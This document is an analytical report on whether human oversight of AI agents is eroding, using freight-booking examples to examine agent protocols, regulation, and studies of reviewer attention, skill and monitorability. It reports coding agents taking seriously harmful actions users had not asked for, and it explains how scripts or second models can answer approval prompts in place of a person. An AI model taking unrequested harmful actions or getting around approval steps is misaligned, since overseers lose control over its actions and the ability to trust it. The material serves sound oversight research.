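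The case that agents gain from training data rests only on an argument by Hadfield and Koh, who do not measure the effect. They suggest that agents generate data as they work, which their makers can use to improve them. They expect these gains to continue longer than similar gains in human work, because agents keep improving with amounts of data that people couldn't absorb, and a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once. If so, the largest users would pull ahead. However, a freight company may not let its supplier train on confidential prices.

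The direct network effect between agents is also unmeasured. A freight agent that can negotiate with 50 carriers' agents should be worth more than one that can reach five, but no A2A figure shows how much more.

### Switching between language models

The language model is one of the easiest parts of an agent to replace. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers bill for. The ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the marketplace's tokens that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, when they had not yet been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

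Some of this movement is only customers upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier. Anthropic's release of a new Sonnet model mostly drew users from older Sonnet models. Customers also respond only moderately to price in the short run. When one host of a model raised its price by 10%, its sales fell by a little more than 10%, even though other hosts were selling the same model.

Larger shifts happened over the following year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their makers can license, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download and run. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23% of the traffic. The two percentages cover slightly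 different groups of models, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. Those laboratories' total traffic still grew, so much of the change came from new work going to other models. But some customers did leave. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that individual applications on OpenRouter do replace older models, so the turnover doesn't come only from new applications displacing old ones. But it notes that the data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and predicts that companies that have tested and approved an integration will switch more slowly. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise argues that users who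 build their work around the first model to solve a problem find it difficult to leave. That is an interpretation of usage patterns, since token counts don't measure how difficult switching would have been for customers who decided against it.

Demirer and colleagues studied more established firms using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, so they seem to have been experimenting with other models more than dividing work among them. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using three models might still have had one supplier. Individuals spread their use more widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 users of AI chat services used 2.83 of them on average, and only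 17.6% used just one. But this was a tech-savvy group, and a person can try another chat service more easily than a company can replace an agent that signs contracts.

This is good evidence that many users can leave a model supplier, but changing supplier doesn't by itself restore human review. Frequent changes may make review harder, because a clerk who has learned that one model tends to miss refrigeration may have to learn a different model's mistakes three months later.

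### Cheaper rewriting of software

AI also reduces the time needed to change the software around the model. In 2025, engineers at Google described 39 code migrations that three developers completed in twelve months. A language model wrote about three quarters of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that it halved the time needed. Airbnb converted about 3,500 test files to a new testing tool in six weeks, after estimating a year and a half to do it by hand. Neither company compared its result with a similar project done without AI, only with an estimate, so the exact savings are uncertain. Models have since become much better at programming, so the savings are probably larger today.

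AI can also write adapters. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and its gateway turns them into MCP tools by reading the company's files and having a language model write the tool descriptions. A freight company could similarly have an AI build a program that condenses four hundred lines of machine messages into a one-page summary for a clerk.

Cheap software development therefore weakens lock-in wherever the obstacle to switching is the company's own code. It helps much less when the obstacle is another company's behaviour, as in the ten-firm market, or the loss of experienced clerks. It also lets a company under pressure from faster rivals remove an approval step as easily as it added one.

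Migrating code is also easier than restoring review. Google and Airbnb knew what the finished code should do and could run tests to check it. A company that adds review must first decide which contracts need it, what the clerk should see, and who may overrule the agent.

### Dependence on one agent system for software

If agents write most of a company's software, the company may come to depend on them to change it too. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that this creates new path dependence. In traditional software engineering, people approve requirements, designs and code, and keep dated versions of them. Coding agents also produce plans, notes and discarded drafts, which they may soon overwrite. Specifications become instructions for the agent, and records of earlier work become material for improving it. Control over the tools and knowledge behind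 software production then matters more.

Suppose a freight company lets one agent system write and maintain its booking software for five years. Its programmers leave or move to other work, and nobody keeps a separate record of why the software works as it does. When the company wants an approval step for large contracts, it asks the same system to add one. The system may do this quickly and well, but if it leaves a way around the step, the company may have nobody who can find it.

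Schieferdecker argues that this dependence exists but does not measure how hard companies find it to leave an agent system. Figures from Uber show why widespread use is poor evidence of dependence. In April 2026, 95% of Uber's engineering organisation used an internal coding agent called Minions, which produced 1,800 code changes a week. Uber had more than 5,000 engineers, so this was at most about one change per engineer every three weeks, and the engineers may have been able to manage without the agent.

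Shared formats make it easier to switch agents. The foundation that runs MCP also maintains AGENTS.md, a standard file for a software project's instructions to coding agents, which a company can reuse with a new supplier's agent. Rival agents also use the same tools. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, publishes an *MCP leaderboard* showing who calls its MCP server. In one week in autumn 2026, Anthropic's models made 64.8% of the calls, OpenAI's 32.1% and xAI's 2.1%. A company that depends on PostHog can therefore change its coding agent and keep this connection, though the figures don't show how many companies have done so.

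### Infrastructure that leaves out oversight

Early technical choices could also make review harder for everyone. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that today's computer systems lack suitable concepts for controlling agents. An operating system runs a program as a "process". It can limit the process's memory or stop it, but it doesn't record the process's goal or the authority that goes with that goal. This mattered little when programmers decided in advance what a program would do. An agent decides what to do while it is running, and an operating system can detect that it is using too much memory but not that it is booking the wrong kind of truck.

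Foster describes missing concepts but gives no evidence that the industry is stuck without them. The paper's history suggests that people can add missing layers later. Databases gained transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do, and nobody had to abandon files. Developers might similarly add approval and record-keeping to existing agents.

Afsar's survey has some data on one such gap. MCP lets the maker of a tool add labels that show, for example, whether it can delete information or only read it. A company could use these labels to send only risky actions to a person for approval. But the labels are optional, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in Afsar's sample had none. Servers in the sample labelled either all their tools or none. If a company required approval for every unlabelled tool, its staff would have to review many harmless requests, but letting them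 all through would allow dangerous actions without review. As the number of servers grows, someone would have to label more tools to fix this.

This installed base does change, however. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 51.1% of registry servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions. Server makers could add labels during such updates, perhaps with an AI writing them. The changes also complicate review, because 40.6% of the servers made them silently. A clerk might approve a tool in March and not know that it does something different in May.

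*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a July 2026 redesign of the protocol, the largest since its release. Before the redesign, some servers had to remember earlier requests, which made it hard to spread heavy traffic across many machines. The maintainers settled on the main changes in December 2025 and released the new version less than eight months later, despite the large number of existing users. The new version also lets a long-running task continue in the background and accept input later. This could give a clerk time to answer, although what the protocols require about approval is a separate question.

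The redesign shows that a large installed base need not prevent technical change. But the redesign saved money for companies with heavy traffic, and a change that slowed agents down might have fewer supporters. The maintainers could add an optional approval feature fairly quickly, but withdrawing a feature that lets agents avoid approval would take longer, because they have promised to wait at least twelve months between announcing the end of a feature and removing it.

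### Which agents gain from the growth?

None of these adoption figures separates agents that work without human review from agents that wait for it. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how its owner configures it, not on which tools it can use. If two freight companies download the same booking server, each adds one download to the total, even if one has a clerk approve every contract and the other lets the agent sign.

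Stein also found that the share of downloads going to tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This makes review more important, but it doesn't show that review is missing, since a person can approve a payment before the tool sends it. In PostHog's figures, 83.9% of agents sign in through OAuth, where a person typically grants access on a login page. That person may not have approved any of the actions that follow.

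The likely sources of increasing returns don't all favour the same design. A tool that looks up freight rates is equally useful with or without an approval step. Training data could favour either design. Agents without review produce more of it because they complete more bookings, but a clerk who rejects a booking and gives a reason tells the developers exactly what went wrong. Faster trading is the clearest gain for agents without review, and the protocol figures don't include it.

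The example of 1,100 firms showed that it matters a great deal how much of the gain from adoption goes to only one design. We can't infer this share from the rapid growth in MCP downloads, which is equally consistent with both designs sharing nearly all of the gain and with their sharing none of it.

A vendor that offers agents with and without an approval step could collect better evidence. It could compare similar loads handled each way, and record how much business companies lose because of the step as more carriers start using fast agents. Suppose companies with approval lose 2% of their loads when a tenth of carriers use fast agents. If the loss rises to 10% when half the carriers use them, adoption is favouring agents without review. If it stays at 2%, the disadvantage of review isn't growing with adoption, and each company can decide for itself whether to accept it.

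## What agent protocols, standards and laws say about human approval

MCP, A2A and the main payment protocols all allow an agent to pause for human approval, but none requires a person to check every action. Their published rules are evidence of what the shared technology permits and of how hard it would be to add review later. Neither these rules nor download counts show whether companies have set up their agents to wait for a person.

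In internet protocols, capitalized words show how binding each rule is. A program that ignores a MUST breaks the protocol. Developers may depart from a SHOULD if they have a good reason, and a MAY leaves the choice to them.

### Pauses in MCP

An MCP connection joins a server to a client, the app that runs the agent. Here the client is the freight company's software and the server is a carrier's booking system. Either one can pause for a person's approval.

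The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that on the client side there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show users what the agent is about to send. But the protocol does not prescribe how to involve users, so an app that books trucks without asking anyone can still follow it. The first version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2024) made the same recommendation, and the maintainers did not change its strength in the July 2026 redesign.

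A freight company can add this kind of approval without help from carriers, provided their offers stay open long enough. Its app shows the clerk the booking and sends it only after the clerk agrees.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the carrier's server can also respond to a booking call by requesting more input, which ends the call. The client puts the question to the user, then sends the call again with the answer attached. According to the protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline or close the question without choosing. The server MAY send such questions but isn't required to, and it MUST NOT send them if the client hasn't declared that it can handle them.

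The question must come with a readable explanation, but the form can hold only simple fields such as text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists. That is enough for "Book this truck for 4,800 euros?" but not for a table comparing the rejected offers, which the server could show by sending the clerk to a web page. Servers can also fill in default answers, so a form could arrive with the approval box already ticked.

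MCP sets no limit on how long a person may take to answer, but it recommends a short expiry for the data that lets a paused call resume, so that attackers can't reuse an old answer. If a server sets the expiry at five minutes and the person takes twenty, the agent has to start again, perhaps at a different price.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for longer jobs. The server decides whether to treat a booking as a long-running task and how long to keep the task. One example allows an hour, but the server can also set no limit. The client cannot require more time. Once the time is up, the server may delete the task and its record. A clerk can ask to cancel the booking, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the booking anyway.

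A pause for input also doesn't have to involve a person. The Model Context Protocol guidance for developers tells clients to present a task's questions "to the user or model". A freight company could therefore have a second AI model answer them, and the carrier's server would receive the same reply whether a person or a model answered.

### Pauses between agents in A2A

The A2A specification lists human involvement and very long tasks among its guiding principles. An agent can mark a task as needing authorization or more input. If the agent supports notifications, it can send one when the task's state changes, so the client doesn't have to stay connected while it waits.

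Requests for authorization can pass along a chain of companies. Suppose a trucking firm's agent needs approval for a detour. It pauses its task and asks the broker's agent, which pauses its own task and asks the shipper's agent, which asks the clerk. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, describes this mechanism and notes that A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. If the clerk approves a 200-euro detour, the trucking firm's agent must not assume that the approval also covers a second detour an hour later, and the companies have to work out for themselves what it does cover.

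AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field that names the action. An MCP call includes the name of the tool, such as "book_truck", so a company can hold every call with that name for approval. An A2A message might read "go ahead with Thursday's truck", and the receiving agent has to infer that this is a booking. Developers could add a label through an extension, but AGNTCY only illustrates what one might look like.

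A2A also provides little record of how an agent reached a decision. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the protocol assumes that the agent on the other end is opaque. A partner sees the agent's description, the task's number and the task's changes of state, but not the agent's plan, memory or tools. This protects a carrier's trade secrets, but a clerk who wants to know why the carrier's agent raised its price may find no record of the reason. Each company decides how much of a task's history its agent returns.

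### Payment protocols

Payment systems have generally assumed that a person clicks "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, replaces the click with a signed document called a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows the buyer either to sign the exact order or to sign conditions in advance and let the agent choose an order that meets them.

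OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. In its original form, the buyer confirms an order inside an AI app such as ChatGPT. The app then gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. The app's maker designs the confirmation screen, so how well the buyer can check the order depends largely on that company.

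| Protocol and version | Pause for a person | Status of the pause | How long it can last | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, 28 July 2026 | The client can ask before a call, and the server can ask during one | Recommended for clients, optional for servers | No fixed limit, but short expiry recommended for a paused call | Left to each application |
| MCP Tasks extension, draft of June 2026 | A running task can wait for input | Optional | The server decides, and can set no limit | The server may delete the task when its time is up |
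| A2A 1.0, March 2026 | A task can wait for input or authorization | Optional | No common limit | Messages and results, kept as each company decides |
| AP2 v0.2, 2026 | The buyer signs an order, or conditions for a later one | Signature required, but it can come in advance | Shortest workable expiry recommended for advance authority | Signed mandates and receipts, with no rule on how long to keep them |
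| Agentic Commerce Protocol, first version, September 2025 | The buyer confirms the order in the AI app | Part of the intended purchase flow | Until the payment token expires | Mainly the seller's order record |

### One purchase with the buyer present, and again without

AP2 was written mainly for shopping, but its steps also fit a freight booking. Suppose a company needs a refrigerated truck to take forty pallets of cheese to Lyon.

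With the buyer present, the agent compares offers and picks one at 4,800 euros. The carrier sends back a signed order with the truck, the date and the price. The agent prepares one mandate for the order and another for the payment. Both contain a code computed from the carrier's order, and any change to the order would change the code. A screen shows the clerk the order and the payment. AP2 does not allow a language model to run this screen, because the model might misstate what the clerk is signing.

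The clerk signs, and the agent sends the payment mandate to the company's payment provider. The provider checks the mandate and releases the means of payment. The agent passes that to the carrier with the order mandate, and the carrier checks that the code matches. If the agent had swapped in an ordinary truck after the clerk signed, the code would not match and the carrier would have to reject the order. The agent then receives receipts for the order and the payment.

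This is human review if the clerk knows freight and has time to read. The clerk may not have enough time, because AP2 leaves the details of offers, including when they expire, to other protocols. If the carrier's offer lapses after ninety seconds, the clerk must review it within that time.

In the second version, the clerk signs the mandates on Monday and goes home. They allow one booking to Lyon by Friday, with one of three named carriers, for at most 5,000 euros. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. At two on Wednesday morning, the agent finds a truck at 4,800 euros and signs the final mandates itself. The carrier receives these along with the clerk's conditions, and its software checks each condition, so an order for 5,200 euros would fail. The agent may try another order under the same authority only after a rejection, which is meant to stop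 it from booking ten trucks with the clerk's one signature.

The conditions cover only what the clerk thought of. If Monday's mandate doesn't mention refrigeration, an unrefrigerated truck at 4,800 euros passes every check and the cheese spoils. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of condition, but somebody has to specify how a computer tests each one, and the carrier's software has to support it.

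Signing conditions in advance isn't human review as defined here, because nobody examines the actual booking before it binds the company. The clerk could still review it on Wednesday morning if the carrier allowed cancellation until noon. The mandates and receipts would help then, because together they prove what the clerk authorized and what the agent ordered, but they would not explain why the agent preferred this carrier to the other two.

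Advance authority, like the freight broker that gets a slow reviewer more time, lets a company keep some control while trading outside its office hours in a market that never closes. It may also reduce the pressure on carriers to keep their offers open. AP2's first version concentrated on purchases with the buyer present. Version 0.2 fully describes purchases both with and without the buyer present, so protocol designers evidently expect demand for the second kind.

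### Could an unused pause disappear?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have marked a feature called sampling for removal, partly because human approval made it hard to build. Sampling, which still works for now, lets a server ask the client's AI model to write something. Few clients had added it since November 2024. The proposal to phase it out attributes the low adoption partly to complexity, since a correct version needs human approval, rules for choosing a model and security measures. It recommends that servers call an AI company's model directly instead, which removes the client's approval step.

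This is a limited example of the worry. The approval was for requests to a language model, not purchases. The proposal also gives other reasons for dropping the feature, including the risk that a malicious server could use it to extract data. The maintainers kept the mechanism that servers use to ask users to confirm an action.

That mechanism works only if both the client and the server support it. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python software kit, if a client's developer hasn't written code to handle questions from servers, the client returns an error for each one and the tool call fails. A developer who tests an agent only with servers that never send questions may not notice the missing code.

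Suppose a freight platform earns 10 euros on each large booking, and asking the buyer to confirm saves it another 2 euros in disputes. If 60% of its customers' agents can handle the confirmation request and the platform refuses the rest, it earns an average of 0.6 × 12 = 7.20 euros per booking requested, compared with 10 euros if it doesn't ask for confirmation. Requiring confirmation would be more profitable only if the platform lost less than about a sixth of its bookings.

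However, the platform doesn't have to refuse anyone, because every MCP request now includes what the client can handle. It can ask the 60% that can answer and let the others book as before, at an average cost of 11.20 euros per booking. On 100,000 large bookings a year, asking saves the platform 120,000 euros. If the feature costs 10,000 euros a year to maintain, the platform should keep it as long as at least 5% of bookings come from agents that can answer. An optional pause can therefore survive when only a small minority use it, though it could disappear quickly if their share falls below that point.

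The risk is greatest for the parts of review that need a partner's support. If a carrier drops server questions, a shipper's own software can still ask a clerk before it books. But if carriers make their offers expire sooner because hardly anyone pauses, that software has no time to ask. None of the protocols sets a minimum time for an offer to stay open, so they neither cause this problem nor prevent it.

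### One place to add approval for everyone

A shared protocol could also make review easier to restore. Without one, a company that uses agents from five suppliers might have to build five approval steps. If all five agents use MCP, their calls can pass through one gateway, a program that checks traffic on its way to the tools.

The July 2026 redesign makes this simpler. Calls sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, a label that a gateway can read without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Carriers can also copy chosen booking details, including whole numbers, into headers. If a carrier did this with the price in euros, a shipper's gateway could hold every "book_truck" call above 20,000 euros for a clerk to review, whichever supplier's agent made it.

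AGNTCY lets an administrator mark a tool as needing approval, and a change to these rules takes effect on the next call. The system stops each call to a marked tool and sends a notification to a person's device. The notification shows the agent, the service and the tool, but a freight clerk, for example, would also need to see the price and the load. The approver has only a short time to respond, so they have to be available.

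The redesign also made it easier for servers to request input from users. Supabase, a database company, had wanted its tools to check with users before acting, but this was difficult under the old rules because its servers keep no memory between requests. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, says in the announcement that the new mechanism lets the tools ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

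A standard also gives regulators something to examine. Prakhar Mehrotra, PayPal's head of AI, told VentureBeat that agents could already make payments, but said of doing so without a standard, "I can't bring that to a regulator." A government could refer to a mandate with agreed contents much more easily than to hundreds of private formats.

These advantages are strongest for the first of the three gaps, the missing pause point. A protocol can also carry a better record if partners agree to send one, but it cannot supply a clerk who knows what a truck to Lyon should cost.

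A protocol also can't guarantee that a person is paying attention. Even if the maintainers changed MCP's SHOULD to a MUST, a server couldn't distinguish an "accept" sent by a person from one sent by a script. AP2's signatures are harder to fake, but they prove only that someone approved the order, not that they read it.

On balance, the texts suggest that today's protocols still allow human review. A company can make its agents pause for approval, and the protocols' maintainers have recently made pausing easier. The texts are weaker evidence about the future, because they leave the decision to companies that may all have the same reason to skip review.

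Clients now declare with every request whether they can put questions to a user, so a large server operator could publish each month the share of clients that can and how long answers take. If most approvals arrive within half a second, no person is reading the questions. A fall in the share would support the worry about lock-in, while a steady share with answers that take a minute or two would be good evidence against it.

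### Laws and official standards

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Together, the two articles cover all three parts of a review-ready design.

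Agent protocols, standards and laws do not require human approval before every action. The EU AI Act requires it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

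Most freight agents fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, but not ordinary purchasing. An agent that books trucks from other firms would therefore not be covered, though a freight company's agent could be if it assigned jobs to drivers based on their behaviour.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU has postponed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve, to 2 August 2028, which gives companies more time to build systems without effective oversight. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and leave the design alone, which would increase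 the number of systems in use that lack review. In Arthur's model, this is the period when supporting designs with review costs least.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning the Act's general duties into requirements that a company can test, and one of their drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. Vendors might then build the same oversight features into all their products, including freight agents that the law doesn't cover, because maintaining two versions costs more than one.

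In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST started an initiative on AI agents that focuses on security, on letting agents from different companies work together, and on proving an agent's identity and authority. In a paper that month, NIST asked how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can approve its actions. An answer could fill the gap that AGNTCY found in A2A, where nobody has defined what an approval covers. But companies follow NIST's standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them, so NIST's work can make approval easier to build but doesn't by itself oblige companies to use it.

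AI companies also set rules for themselves. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027, so for now it records what the company says it wants. This kind of control is also different from review, because a freight company could shut down an obedient agent at any time and still not know which of the previous night's 300 bookings was wrong.

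## Studies of whether people can still review what agents do

A protocol can make an agent wait for a person's approval, and a law can make a company appoint a reviewer, but the reviewer still needs attention, skill, time and readable records. These are complements of review, as trained typists were of the typewriter. If they decline while agents work unreviewed, a company that later restores its approval step may find that it catches very few mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are most common, and some comes from medicine and science. How far it applies to other workplaces, such as a freight office, is a matter of judgement.

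### Attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every action unless the user changed the settings. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people used it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

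Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each step seldom needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step, while someone who lets the agent run can watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Less approval therefore need not mean less oversight. For example, a freight clerk who approves nothing but stops the agent when it starts looking up the wrong kind of truck may prevent the same mistake as one who approves all twenty steps of a booking.

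However, the figures don't show that oversight remained effective. People interrupt an agent to add something they forgot as well as to correct it, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped earlier. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some users may have eventually changed a default they had disliked. Interrupting also works only while somebody is watching, which excludes unattended tasks such as a booking made at two in the morning.

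A later test measured how often people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company. In each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

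Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a program that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of them (89.0%) and missed 116. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

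Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify changing it. The testers had no stake in the code, and people protecting their own company's systems might be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people instead of tracking the same people as they tired. Even with these limits, 13.6% is so low that a bare request to approve, repeated dozens of times, looks like a poor safeguard.

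People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A freight company could ask its clerk about one plan for the week's large contracts instead of forty separate steps. This software change might take a few weeks. Attention lost during a long session presumably returns after a rest, though the experiment didn't test this.

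In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default added a check for the many users who had already stopped reviewing actions. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

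These users aren't locked in, since they can restore manual approval with one setting. If the program catches more than they do, they have little reason to restore it. But the program looks for actions such as deleting a database or leaking a password. It may not flag 4,800 euros as too much for a truck to Lyon, so a person still has to judge whether the price is reasonable.

### Skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill through using AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 examinations. After the system arrived, they used it in some examinations but not others.

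Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI system was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

Loss of skill is only one possible cause. The study had no comparison clinics that never used AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier, and tired doctors may find less. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the first. The study didn't follow the doctors afterward, so it can't distinguish lost knowledge from a habit of waiting for the highlight. A habit might disappear within weeks of switching the system off. The study also measured how well doctors work unaided, which is related to judging an AI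 system's output but isn't the same.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, too small a difference to rule out chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is much of what a reviewer does.

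How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas did well on the quiz, and those who handed it the whole task did badly. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The experiment was also small and used a chat assistant that didn't act on its own. It covered only one session, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months.

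Hila's assumption that delegation weakens people's ability to evaluate results therefore has some support, but only over short periods. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely on AI too much in areas slightly outside their own, as when an experienced programmer works in a new language. They connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over just when something unusual has happened.

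If a company wants to bring back human review, clerks who never learned to price loads will probably be a bigger problem than clerks who are out of practice, as Krakauer's model suggested. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming experiment measured how long training or retraining would take.

### Time

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the software. Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a study of 100,000 developers by three economists at MIT and the Wharton School. Once developers were using agents that work alongside them, they produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more finished releases. If all the extra code went into pull requests, the average pull request was about five times as long as before.

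The economists estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it, including review, integration and distribution. It came to 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows the effect. With equal weights, which are invented here, output is

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is what the AI produces, H is the human work and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling X alone raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%, because the human work holds everything else back.

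The same pressure could build up in freight. A clerk who checks 40 contracts a day at ten minutes each has a full day's work. If agents bring in 65% more contracts, the clerk has 66 to check and about six minutes for each. The company can hire more clerks, let contracts wait, or accept quicker checks. In the software trade press, *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) calls review the next bottleneck.

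A review bottleneck is also a sign that people are still reviewing. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, and that code was subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's coverage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

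Neither percentage measures review. An engineer who tells an agent what to build has steered the change even if they never read the result, and a colleague may carefully read one of the other 12% of changes before it is added to the product. To find out how much agent-written code enters a product unread, a company would have to record whether anyone opened each change, for how long, and whether they asked for corrections.

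Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after the projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agent activity. The cause is therefore probably some wider change in software development. Developers who worked with agents did write 77% longer descriptions of their changes and test them somewhat more thoroughly.

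Awan's study is the best evidence against the idea that agents make a team's reviewers careless. Its design can rule out a large effect limited to the projects that adopted agents, but not one that spreads through the whole profession, and that gap matters for lock-in. If quick reviews become normal in projects with agents and the habit then spreads to everyone else, the comparison would show no difference between the groups. Developers in the comparison projects may also have used AI privately.

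Reviewers' time is still the easiest of the four things to restore, because a company can buy it.

### Records

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It calls this monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review. The monitor is now often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

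In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews, existing research and internal analysis to forecast how AI oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode without intervention. The institute then tracked the relevant properties when it tested new models before their release. From these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

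These results mainly concern monitoring by other AI systems, but they can also matter to a clerk who never reads an agent's reasoning. If a program chooses which ten of the day's 500 bookings the clerk sees, the clerk never sees a bad booking that the program misses. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight also means understanding an incident after it happens, and poor records make that harder too.

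A freight company can log what its agents do, but it can't ensure that a model's written reasoning is accurate. For that, it depends on whether a few AI developers are willing to give up some speed or performance to keep the reasoning readable.

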